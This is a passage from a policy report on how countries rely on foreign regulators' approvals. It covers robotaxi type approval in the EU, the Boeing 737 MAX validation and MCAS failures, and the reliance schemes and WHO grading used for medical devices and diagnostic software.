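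EU type approval would let the company register the design in every member state, up to the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type each year. In its 2022 regulation, the European Commission planned to set technical requirements for unlimited production by July 2024, but the limit still applies to robotaxis. Pony.ai and Verne want more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. They could reach that number in the second year, though they would still need each country's permission to carry passengers.

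The limit restricts the business more than the collection of safety evidence. At 300 kilometres a day, 1,500 cars would cover 300 million kilometres in under two years, much faster than any fleet now running in Dubai or Zagreb. For that distance to count as combined evidence, the cars would have to use comparable software and the host countries would have to pool their crash reports. A single route to Zagreb airport will take far longer to produce the same evidence, but Croatia can stop the cars there without asking any other government if they do badly.

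## The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on the manufacturer's home regulator

Dubai collects at least some evidence of its own before a foreign robotaxi carries passengers. Most countries that import airliners collect very little, because testing a new model takes years and more engineers than they employ. They depend instead on the aviation authority in the manufacturer's home country. This system has a very good safety record, but under it the Boeing 737 MAX entered service around the world with a dangerous flaw in its flight controls. Two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people.

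### How an aircraft approval crosses borders

The aviation authority of the country where an aircraft is designed (the state of design) examines the model and issues a type certificate. For Boeing, this is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline then registers its aircraft in its own country, whose authority issues a certificate of airworthiness for each one. Before doing this for a new foreign model, that authority may validate the type certificate by reviewing the foreign approval and issuing its own. Some authorities accept the foreign certificate without a review.

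Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires countries to recognise a visiting aircraft's airworthiness certificate if the requirements behind it meet the treaty's minimum standards. An Ethiopian 737 can therefore land in Nairobi without a Kenyan inspection. But the article doesn't oblige Ethiopia to accept the FAA's judgement when it registers a 737. Countries with aircraft industries often have bilateral agreements that set out how much of each other's certification work they will accept and what they will review again.

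An authority validating an aircraft has more freedom than a party to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement. It can ask for documents, add conditions or refuse. In practice, it can do only as much as its staff and time allow.

### Ten days in Renton

Indonesian law requires validation of every imported aircraft type. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes how the country validated the MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. From 3 to 12 April, a team from Indonesia's civil aviation directorate visited Boeing in Renton, near Seattle. The team had a leader and inspectors for engines, avionics and flight testing. Boeing presented the aircraft's systems, and the team discussed three FAA papers covering the applicable rules, the compliance checklist and environmental requirements.

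The team ran out of time and asked for an extension. The discussions produced nine additional requirements on subjects such as bilingual placards, ditching at sea and the safest place to put a bomb found on board. None of their titles refers to flight controls. Indonesia finished the validation in May.

Boeing did mention the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the automated function behind both crashes, in its presentation. It's unclear whether the inspectors learned that MCAS relied on one sensor, or that Boeing had made it four times as powerful a year earlier.

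Malaysia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates carried out similar validations at Boeing at the same time. If all four authorities heard the same presentation and read the same FAA papers, they were likely to miss the same things, so the extra reviews may have added little safety.

It is less clear what Ethiopia examined before the MAX entered service there. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by the country's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), covers the FAA's certification process and the Ethiopian authority's response to a later FAA directive. The captain of the Ethiopian aircraft that crashed had taken computer-based training in July 2018 on the differences between the MAX and the older 737, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

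### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, which affected its handling when the nose was high. Boeing added MCAS to meet the certification rules and to make the aircraft handle enough like the older model that pilots could switch without simulator training. MCAS activated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

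The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down even in normal flight. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released it. Pulling back on the control column, which normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim on a 737, didn't stop MCAS. To disable it, the pilots had to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

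Boeing's original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after flight tests, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. Since the stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, two activations without correction could take it to the end of its travel. At 0.27 degrees per second, a full activation took

$$\frac{2.5}{0.27}\approx 9.3\text{ seconds.}$$

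Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, before the stabiliser had moved more than about 1.1 degrees. In the Lion Air crash, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, as most pilots would, but used the trim switch only after MCAS had pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

### The wrong hazard rating

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" because it assumed pilots could easily counter it. Under the FAA guidance that KNKT describes, a major failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" failure, which is one that prevents a safe landing.

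The sensor itself was fairly reliable. Boeing counted 25 false or genuine stall warnings during or shortly after take-off on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. Angle-of-attack faults caused most of them. This rate was far below the limit for a major failure and close to the limit for a hazardous one, but about a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic one. So the main mistake was misjudging how a sensor fault would affect the aircraft.

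The rating also meant that Boeing didn't have to carry out detailed studies to find single points of failure or use a second sensor input. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but didn't simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots didn't have to deal with the shaking control column and the conflicting speed and altitude readings that a real sensor fault would cause. Boeing's staff discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to correct each movement fully.

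KNKT concluded that no simulator test for the hazard assessment moved the stabiliser to the new 2.5-degree limit. A Boeing note reproduced in the same document records a low-speed evaluation at maximum authority, rated "minor", so the two accounts don't quite match.

### How the change got past the FAA

The FAA allows approved manufacturers to make many certification findings on its behalf. Boeing has had this authority since 2009 and selects the employees who use it. A 2011 US government audit cited by KNKT found that company representatives made about 90% of the compliance findings for a new design at one manufacturer. Indonesia therefore relied on the FAA, which relied largely on Boeing.

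After the second crash, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) to examine the certification. Its team had 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of Indonesia, Brazil, China and the United Arab Emirates. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) accepts delegation as normal practice but finds that the FAA supervised it poorly in this case. The FAA may have had too few specialists on the project because it lacked resources, and some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had little experience in important technical areas. The team also heard that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were put under undue pressure.

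Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger limit before the certification flights and updated one description of the system. But it didn't update the safety assessment for the stabiliser, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. In discussions that began the same month as the redesign, Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. As a result, the FAA board that set the training requirements didn't fully understand MCAS.

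Different groups in the FAA therefore each knew some of the details. JATR believes that if the technical staff had known all of them, they would probably have asked for a special analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface a pilot moves with the control column.

The problem was harder to see because the FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. For such a derivative, examiners concentrate on the changes and the parts they affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and the changes didn't affect them, so they didn't need a new review, even though a powerful new function depended on them. JATR recommended that examiners also look at unchanged parts that can affect a change.

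These gaps would also have misled a careful foreign inspector. If Indonesia's team had asked for the stabiliser safety assessment in April 2017, it would have found the old limit of 0.6 degrees.

### Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement, which an American workshop had repaired, was misaligned by about 21 degrees. The mechanics should have recorded the results of an installation test but didn't. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser, then flew on to Jakarta by hand. The captain's report left out the stall warning and the cut-out switches, so the next crew didn't learn how serious the fault had been.

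That crew took off from Jakarta on the morning of 29 October as Lion Air Flight 610. The captain kept countering MCAS with the trim switch, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The stabiliser moved further out of position each time, until the force needed on the column reached more than 100 pounds; the regulatory limit is 75. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

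On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, authorities around the world, including Ethiopia's, told airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but didn't require formal training. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

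Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian investigators named repeated MCAS commands caused by a false angle-of-attack reading as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the crew could still have recovered by following the existing procedures. NTSB (2022) published its comments itself after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report. Even if the NTSB is right about the crew, the instructions issued after the first crash weren't enough to prevent the second. They relied on two startled pilots making the right diagnosis, which pilots will sometimes fail to do.

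### Who grounded the MAX first

On 11 March, the day after the second crash, the FAA reaffirmed that the MAX was airworthy, saying it had no evidence from the crashes that would justify action. Other authorities acted before the FAA did.

| March 2019 | Who acted | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet | Its own crash that day |
| 11 | China, then Indonesia nine hours later | China awaited the investigation; Indonesia wanted to inspect its aircraft |
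| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, India, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Fiji and others | The EU cited similarities to the Lion Air data and two fatal crashes of a new model in under six months |
| 13 | Canada, the United States, Brazil and others | Canada cited new information; the US cited new evidence of similarities between the crashes |
| 14 | Ethiopia, Japan, Mexico, Russia and others | Formal orders after most of the fleet had stopped flying |

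All 387 aircraft were grounded by 18 March, 96 of them by China's order. Canada's transport minister said on 12 March that he would board a MAX that day, then banned the aircraft on 13 March.

Regulators didn't need to know about MCAS to ground the aircraft early. The European authority gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as one reason for acting. Fiji and Equatorial Guinea, which grounded the aircraft a day before the United States, had no more technical evidence than the FAA.

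A rough calculation shows how much they could infer from the crashes alone. JATR gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. KNKT estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by October 2018, or 250,000 flights if each took two hours. At the rate of 8,600 flights a week that the fleet had reached by March, the 19 weeks between the crashes add at most about 160,000. If the MAX had been as safe as the average airliner, the expected number of fatal crashes $\mu$ and the chance of two or more would have been

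$$\mu=\frac{410{,}000}{2{,}500{,}000}\approx 0.16,\qquad P(\geq 2)=1-e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)\approx 1\%.$$

Bad luck can't be ruled out at 1%, especially as any one of the many aircraft types may have an unlucky year. But both aircraft had crashed soon after take-off, which made coincidence less likely, and a grounding can be lifted within days if the suspicion proves wrong. I think the authorities that acted on 11 and 12 March were right to do so on this evidence, and that the FAA was asking for a level of proof better suited to a permanent ban.

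### What Brazil had noticed

When Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency (ANAC) suspended the MAX, it said that its own evaluation, published in January 2018, had identified differences between the 737 models, and that it had asked for pilots to be trained on MCAS. Airlines had to show evidence of the training before they could start operating the aircraft. If this account is accurate, Brazil had required training on a function that the FAA had allowed Boeing to leave out of the manual.

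The dates in ANAC's *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021) are consistent with the agency's claim. ANAC staff assessed Boeing's proposed pilot training in Miami in October 2017, and the agency issued the report's first edition on 10 January 2018. The initial evaluation team consisted of a chairman, an evaluator pilot and a pilot who acted as the test subject. The 2021 edition includes requirements added after the crashes, so it can't confirm what the first edition required on MCAS. The claim is plausible, but ANAC made it after the second crash, when it had reason to emphasise its foresight.

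Brazil's evaluation compared what pilots needed to know on the new aircraft and the old one. It could reveal that MCAS existed and that pilots should learn about it, which would have been useful, since KNKT believes that knowledge of MCAS would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances. But even taken at face value, the agency's announcement doesn't suggest that it had discovered MCAS's dependence on one sensor or questioned the hazard rating. Brazil let the aircraft into service, and grounded it on the same day the United States did.

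Brazil is also an unusual importer because it is home to the aircraft maker Embraer, so its aviation authority certifies airliners itself. A three-person team from such an authority can draw on experience that most countries lack.

A small team could still have asked which functions on the MAX can move a flight control without a pilot's command, how many sensors each one uses, and what happens in the simulator if one of those sensors fails and the pilots get every resulting alarm. The second question has a one-word answer, and Boeing could have run the simulator test in an afternoon. Neither answer depends on the safety assessment with the outdated limit.

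A visiting team might not have known to ask about MCAS. Boeing presented it as a background extension of an existing trim system, and the team had ten days to cover engines, electrics, flight controls and much else. Even the 2019 review team, which knew which function to investigate and spent two weeks with Boeing's certification documents, found them so extensive and fragmented that it was hard to assess whether MCAS fully complied. A modest review could have caught MCAS's reliance on a single sensor by asking the right question, but it couldn't have established that the rest of the aircraft was safe.

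### What changed after the crashes

Foreign regulators scrutinized the MAX far more closely before its return to service than before its first approval. In September 2020, the Brazilian, European and Canadian authorities joined the FAA in evaluating the new software, the revised checklists and the proposed training. ANAC reported that around twenty Brazilian engineers and pilots took part in the recertification. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots must complete special ground and flight training.

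The FAA lifted its grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. A week later Brazil became the second country to clear the aircraft and adopted the FAA's directive, according to AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight*. Brazil still relied on the FAA, but its regulator had helped examine the evidence. The European Union waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume MAX flights until January 2023.

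In December 2020 the United States also began requiring manufacturers by law to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. This helps importing countries because their inspectors work largely from what the FAA has collected.

The FAA acted faster the next time. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the agency grounded the affected aircraft the next day, although no one had died. The fault arose in production, so even a perfect design review would have missed it.

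It's much less clear whether ordinary validations have changed. The joint work of 2019 and 2020 followed two disasters, when Boeing badly needed foreign approval. As of 2026, there is little public evidence on whether a country such as Indonesia or Ethiopia now gets more time, more documents or a larger team when it validates a new airliner.

### Did reliance fail?

Critics say the MAX shows that countries shouldn't trust a foreign regulator to keep their passengers safe. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the 2019 review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. Defenders of the system reply that it has approved thousands of aircraft that fly safely, and that Boeing and the FAA were at fault.

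The safety record of no more than one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights strongly supports the defenders. Most of the countries that benefit from it could never have certified an airliner themselves, because each would have needed specialists that even the FAA was short of. Indonesia's airworthiness standards for large aircraft also match the American ones, so a second full examination would have applied the same rules to much the same documents.

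I think the defenders are mostly right about the first crash. Boeing produced the design and the hazard rating, the FAA accepted them, and Indonesia had little chance of finding the flaw in ten days. Reliance did spread the mistake, because one weak certification put the aircraft on dozens of national registers. But the realistic alternative for most of those countries was to buy another aircraft they couldn't examine either.

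Other countries' regulators had less excuse for failing to prevent the second crash. By November 2018, every authority with a MAX on its register knew that a function missing from the manual had contributed to 189 deaths. Without certifying anything, each could have required simulator practice with a failed sensor or grounded its own MAX aircraft until Boeing changed the software. The groundings of March 2019 show that they had the legal power to act alone. In November, however, they passed on Boeing's instructions and trusted the FAA's judgement that these were enough, although the FAA was now judging the consequences of its own approval.

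## Medical devices: formal reliance on foreign regulators

Health regulators deal with foreign approvals far more often than aviation authorities do, because there are many more kinds of medical devices than airliners, from thermometers to imaging machines. Few countries have the specialists to examine them all. According to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, and oversight of diagnostic tests and other devices is even weaker. Health regulators have therefore written more detailed rules than most other regulators on how one authority may use another's work.

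WHO's policy on regulators (2021, since revised) gives two reasons for relying on a foreign authority. A regulator may have the right expertise but too few people, or it may lack the expertise altogether. Only a regulator with specialists is likely to spot a gap in a foreign assessment.

### Work-sharing, abridged review and recognition

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) sorts reliance into three forms. One is work-sharing, in which several regulators divide a task or do it together. The main example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit of a manufacturer serves several countries. The participating regulators decide together which organisations may carry out the audits, and they assess those organisations every year. Regulators that don't help run the programme can still use its reports instead of sending their own inspectors. An audit covers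 how a company designs and makes its products, so it can't establish that a particular device works.

In an abridged review, the authority examines part of the application and relies on a foreign assessment for the rest. Singapore and Brazil offer this route.

Recognition is the fullest form of reliance on foreign regulators. A device with the European CE mark can be sold in all 27 EU countries and several others. Australian law lists foreign authorities whose approvals the country accepts as evidence. IMDRF classes this as recognition, although the Australian regulator still audits some applications, depending on the type of device and its record abroad, and every device must meet Australian safety requirements.

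*From Concept To Practice*, a paper by APACMed, the association of medical device companies in Asia and the Pacific, describes how Australia uses that freedom. The paper covers a closed workshop APACMed held with regulators in Bangkok in December 2025. Australian officials described cases in which they accepted an overseas certificate but approved the device for a narrower use, or required the company to collect long-term data on patients.

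The law often determines which form of reliance a country can use. IMDRF gives the example of a regulator that could legally accept foreign audit results but not foreign decisions on a device's technical file. The regulator accepted the audits straight away and used abridged reviews for the files while it worked on changing the law.

### One application, step by step

Brazil's health regulator, ANVISA, has an abridged route called "optimized review" for medical devices already approved elsewhere, such as an ultrasound scanner. ANVISA accepts approvals from foreign authorities whose practices it considers in line with its own.

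The company declares that its scanner meets ANVISA's conditions for the route. It also submits the foreign approval document, which must identify the scanner, its manufacturer, its intended use and the instructions that the foreign authority authorised. The company may add technical reports from that authority.

ANVISA then applies its sameness test, which requires the scanner to be "essentially identical" to the approved one. Regulators in Bangkok described a simpler test for borderline cases, based on whether the difference changes the basis for the foreign authority's decision. A new plug wouldn't, but new image-processing software might.

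IMDRF suggests limiting the local review to requirements unique to the market and points that need confirming. For the scanner, these might include the Portuguese instructions and the local electricity supply. Faiza Alzadjali of Oman's health ministry warned in Bangkok that asking for too many documents adds work without making devices safer.

IMDRF lets each authority set its own deadlines but recommends shorter reviews to encourage companies to use the route. ANVISA can ask for more data before it makes the final decision. If the scanner injures patients, ANVISA is still responsible for that decision, even though it relied on a foreign regulator.

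Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) asks for proof of the foreign approval and a summary of the technical documents. The scanner's intended use in Singapore must be essentially the same as the use approved abroad.

A company can supply all these documents without showing what worried the foreign reviewers. The reviewers' full reports may contain trade secrets or internal discussions, so a regulator may need an agreement with the foreign authority, and sometimes the manufacturer's permission, to see them. Public information is probably enough for a well-established product, but for a new kind of software the reviewers' doubts may be the most useful part of the file.

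### Whose approval counts

A regulator also has to check what a foreign approval involved. IMDRF describes an authority with four device risk classes that wanted to rely on a foreign authority with three. When it compared the two systems, it found that the foreign authority didn't register low-risk devices. The first authority left those devices out of the scheme because there was no assessment to rely on.

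A regulator can also rely on an approval that was itself based on another regulator's review. Singapore's health minister has named nine places that refer to HSA approvals of devices or medicines, including Malaysia, Thailand, South Africa and Switzerland, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines attains WHO top rating*. HSA's abridged route relies on other authorities' reviews. If HSA shortened its review of a device because of an American approval, and Malaysia then shortened its own because of HSA's, only the American regulator would have fully examined the device.

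IMDRF advises regulators to decide whether to accept decisions based on abridged reviews. It also suggests choosing an authority that many others rely on. Wide reliance is a reasonable sign of a good reputation, but it adds no evidence about a device when every country is relying on the same assessment.

### How WHO grades regulators

WHO offers several kinds of judgement that are easy to confuse.

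| WHO label | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity level, 1 to 4 | An assessment of a country's regulatory system | How well the regulator handles other kinds of product |
| Full listing | The regulator's performance over time, once it has reached level 3 | Whether a particular device is safe |
| Transitional listing for devices | Earlier recognition by WHO and membership of IMDRF's management committee | How the regulator would do in a full evaluation |
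| Prequalification | One product and the evidence for it | Whether using the product improves care in a particular country |

A level 1 country has only some elements of a regulatory system. A level 2 regulator performs some of the essential tasks, a level 3 system is stable and works well, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. In 2025, WHO estimated that two-thirds of its member states' regulators were below level 3.

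A good WHO rating for regulating medicines doesn't cover medical devices. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth African country to reach maturity level 3, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Its rating applies to medicines and imported vaccines, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026), so a hospital there can't take it as evidence that anyone has checked its scanners.

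WHO's grading tool for devices is newer. It was piloted between July 2022 and September 2023, according to Sillo (2025) in *WHO Regulatory Updates*. A WHO-led international team assessed Singapore in February 2026, and HSA became the first national authority to reach level 4 for devices, according to the health minister's address, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung*. Other countries have begun by grading themselves. WHO (2025) planned to help seven African countries do so that September, covering their legal systems, company licensing and monitoring of devices in use.

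Some governments build these grades into their own rules. Uzbekistan recognises medicines regulators that have reached level 4, so it can rely on Singapore's approvals, and HSA reports that the two countries are exploring the same arrangement for devices. This spares a small authority the work of investigating foreign regulators, but it also makes Uzbekistan's rule depend on the quality of WHO's assessment.

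To get a full listing, a regulator must have reached level 3 overall and meet the level 4 indicators for the tasks and products it wants the listing to cover. WHO then evaluates how consistently the regulator performs those tasks. A regulator can't qualify by relying entirely on others for them. The first listing lasts five years, and WHO can remove a regulator whose performance declines, publishing its reasons.

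### The transitional list of July 2026

WHO doesn't yet have a full evaluation process for device regulators, so it has published a temporary list. The twelve entries in WHO (2026) are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European network, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European network consists of the European Commission and the authorities of 30 countries.

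WHO compiled its interim list of twelve regulatory authorities for medical devices from those its own product assessments already recognised and from the members of IMDRF's management committee. It didn't evaluate the twelve afresh, although the press release carried in DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* describes them as having demonstrated established performance.

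WHO created the listing system to replace an older label, "stringent regulatory authority", which for medicines depended largely on membership of an international body. But for devices, membership still counts until the evaluations begin. WHO still has to agree with each authority on exactly what its listing covers. It accepts no liability for how others use the list, and those users remain responsible for their decisions.

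The Brazilian government's *Regulatory Convergence* states that the list is valid for five years. According to WHO's notes, that period starts only when WHO publishes guidance on how it will evaluate device regulators, so the list could remain valid well beyond July 2031.

The list still gives a ministry with no device specialists a defensible starting point and saves it months of research. But the ministry must decide for itself whether to trust all twelve equally for, say, heart implants, and the list contains no evidence on that.

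### Using WHO as the examiner

A country can also rely on WHO's assessment of a product, called prequalification. WHO began prequalifying vaccines for United Nations programmes in 1987 and now lists more than 1,700 products. A manufacturer submits a technical file and samples, and WHO may inspect its factory. Many UN agencies and donors require prequalification before they buy medicines or diagnostic tests in bulk, so it affects what reaches clinics even in countries with no device regulator.

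WHO also has a collaborative registration procedure for diagnostic tests. National authorities that sign up aim to register a prequalified test within 90 days. The procedure probably suits African regulators better than building a reliance scheme from scratch, because WHO supplies the assessment and supports participating authorities.

The procedure seems to be quick but little used. By October 2024, WHO (2024) had counted 33 participating authorities and 43 registrations, which took 48 days on average. Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, reports 41 agreements and 41 registrations in 2025, an average of one registration per participating authority, with a median time of 71 days. A separate WHO update puts total registrations since the procedure began at 105.

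These times don't show how much faster the procedure is, because WHO doesn't compare them with how long the same authorities took before they joined. Use may be so low because manufacturers don't think small markets are worth an application, or because authorities are registering the tests by other routes. WHO plans to extend the procedure to devices that mature regulators have assessed, which would make it useful for far more products.

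### What the device industry reports

APACMed represents companies that want faster approvals and fewer documents, and its paper reflects those interests. The paper says reliance has moved "from concept to necessity" but includes no review times, staff savings or safety results. It is more useful as a record of what regulators find difficult, because officials from Australia, Bhutan, Egypt, Indonesia, Japan, Laos and several other places took part.

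Regulators named lack of trust between authorities as a major obstacle to reliance. Finding out how foreign regulators reach decisions gave them more trouble than scientific differences between countries. Some worried that their reviewers would lose skills, or that politicians would see reliance as giving up national control. Agnes Sitta Kijo of WHO added that outdated laws often stop regulators who are otherwise ready.

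The paper also criticises "vanity metrics", such as the number of agreements signed. WHO's 41 agreements are a good example, since they produced so few registrations. APACMed would instead measure review time saved, staff hours moved to riskier products and how early regulators detect safety problems. These measures are sensible, and regulators could collect the first two without new technology. Until they do, the claim that reliance speeds up access to devices is plausible but largely unproven.

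### Software that changes after approval

Software updates make it hard to keep a device the same across countries. Participants at the Bangkok workshop said approvals can start as "apple and apple" and become "apple and banana" as countries accept different updates. They considered handling post-approval changes the least developed part of reliance.

WHO's draft requirements for software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays show one way to track software versions. WHO (2024) asks the manufacturer for a table listing every version mentioned in its evidence, what changed in each and why, and which tests and clinical studies used it. If a study used an older version, the manufacturer has to explain why the results still apply. Any foreign marketing certificate must be for the version being submitted.

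An office with no AI specialists could copy most of this. A clerk can compare the version number on the certificate with those in the study and on the hospital's computer. This check matters because software can change after it is evaluated. WHO first recommended such software in 2021 after analysing three products, and all three had newer versions by June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

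Reviewing every update in full would overwhelm most regulators. For changes to prequalified products, WHO asks for fewer documents when the expected impact is low. It checks that the manufacturer has categorized the change correctly and, if so, approves it at the screening stage. This works well for a new label or supplier. Minor changes to diagnostic software are harder to identify in advance, because a small adjustment can alter which patients the program flags.

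A country could have trouble noticing the difference afterwards. Suppose a program finds 90% of patients with a disease, and an update lowers this to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the country would need this many confirmed cases under each version:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times 0.10+0.87\times 0.13)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}770$$

A small country may take years to confirm that many cases, and by then the manufacturer will have released several more versions. The country would do better to keep a fixed set of local images with known diagnoses and test each new version on them before clinics switch to it.

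Changes authorised in advance make the problem worse. If the foreign regulator has agreed to a range of future updates, the manufacturer can release them without a new decision, so the importing country has no new certificate to look for. The importing authority would need a copy of the agreed plan and a notice each time the manufacturer used it. It could insist on approving each update itself, but its patients might then be left with an old version with a known fault. Participants in Bangkok reported that duplicate reviews already delay improvements and make companies less willing to offer updates in smaller markets.

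Online sales remove another safeguard. A scanner usually arrives through an importer, which can apply for approval, keep records of buyers and pass on recall notices. A clinic can use a diagnostic program through a website, with no importer involved and no shipment for customs officers to stop, and the manufacturer can change the program for every user at once. The government can still tell public hospitals which products and versions they may use, but those rules don't cover private clinics or patients at home.

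Even an unchanged program may perform differently on different patients, and a regulator comparing version numbers would not detect this. Fischer, Lalla-Edward and colleagues, in *Should Digital Interventions for HIV Self-Testing Be Regulated with World Health Organization Prequalification?* (2025), cite an algorithm that scored patients' need for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those eligible for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

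### Digital tools for HIV self-testing

Fischer and colleagues propose that WHO examine software for countries that can't do so themselves. They focus on apps and messaging services that guide people through an HIV test at home, offer counselling, record the result and direct them to a clinic. About 50 such tools have appeared in peer-reviewed research.

Fischer and colleagues cite earlier research on fifteen countries in eastern, central and southern Africa. Seven had no process for regulating medical devices, and seven were still developing one. Only South Africa had an established process, and it didn't yet require approval for software.

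They argue that these tools would be a low-risk way for WHO to learn how to assess software, since people who test positive at home still need a confirmatory test. Prequalification might also help the tools spread. In 2015 only two countries included HIV self-testing in their national strategies. WHO recommended it in 2016 and prequalified the first test kit in 2017, and the number of countries then rose above 40. The recommendation probably accounts for much of that rise, so it's hard to tell how much prequalification added.

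The time and fees required for prequalification could shut out the companies best placed to serve African patients. The process can take up to 18 months, and the fees can reach $31,000, which is a lot for a start-up. Fewer than 2% of WHO's prequalified HIV medicines came from African manufacturers. Three of the six authors own shares in a company that makes these digital tools, though they present the drawbacks fairly.

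WHO has since moved into software, but it started with a riskier product, tuberculosis X-ray software that must be able to replace a human reader. A radiologist is therefore less likely to catch an error. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* lists this software among the products it began accepting for pilot assessment in 2026, and WHO (2026) announced the wider programme on 25 September. WHO also lacks enough reviewers on its own staff. In April, WHO (2026) advertised for outside consultants to review manufacturers' files and later changes.

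### Does reliance keep regulators weak?

Critics worry that a country that relies on foreign regulators will never learn to judge devices itself. Supporters point to Singapore and Australia, which used reliance from the start and now serve as references for other countries. Singapore's HSA began by using assessments from a few established regulators, but its staff still reviewed selected parts of each application. They learned from the foreign reviewers' reasoning and cut back their own checks only as they gained experience.

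This shows that a regulator can rely on others while its own expertise grows. APACMed goes further and treats the two countries as confirmation that reliance builds capacity. But both are rich and could afford to hire specialists, which may also explain their capacity. Testing the claim would require counting the regulators that relied on others for twenty years and stayed weak. Thailand is a more useful example for a poorer country. Despite frequent changes of leadership, it moved from pilots covering a few products to whole classes of device, and it now has an arrangement with Singapore that includes monitoring after sale.

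The form of reliance probably matters more than the amount. Reviewers can learn from an abridged review because they read part of the file, but under recognition they may not have one. A regulator that handles 200 applications a year could pick ten at random and review them in full. This would train its staff and show how often they disagree with the foreign authority, a rate that IMDRF advises regulators to track.

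The importing authority always makes the final decision legally, which supporters of reliance cite in response to concerns about national control. Indonesia also had the final decision on the 737 MAX, but the right to refuse a product is of limited use to an authority that can't tell when to use it.

The objection about local monitoring is the hardest to answer. HSA moved staff from duplicate reviews to monitoring devices in use, but a ministry that never had reviewers has no staff to move. Reliance may therefore bring in more devices without adding anyone to monitor them. WHO is working on a global database of safety notices, but Prat notes that many regulators publish theirs as PDF files, which makes them hard to collect automatically.

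Even if a ministry requires manufacturers to report foreign recalls, it can act on a report only if it knows which hospitals and clinics use the device. It can ask the importer of a scanner, but if the device is a program on a website, the manufacturer may be the only one that knows.

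## Tuberculosis X-ray software: approved abroad, adjusted locally

Users of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays have to decide how suspicious an X-ray must look before the patient gets a laboratory test. The right threshold depends on the patients, the laboratory's capacity and the version of the software, so a foreign approval cannot settle it. Even a country with no device regulator therefore has to do some testing of its own.

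### A score and a threshold

More than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and health authorities never learn about more than three million of them. Chest X-rays reveal many cases that questions about coughs and fevers miss, but the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists to read them. The software gives each X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. If the score reaches the chosen threshold, staff ask the person for a sputum sample, and a laboratory tests it for the bacteria, usually with a cartridge test called Xpert.

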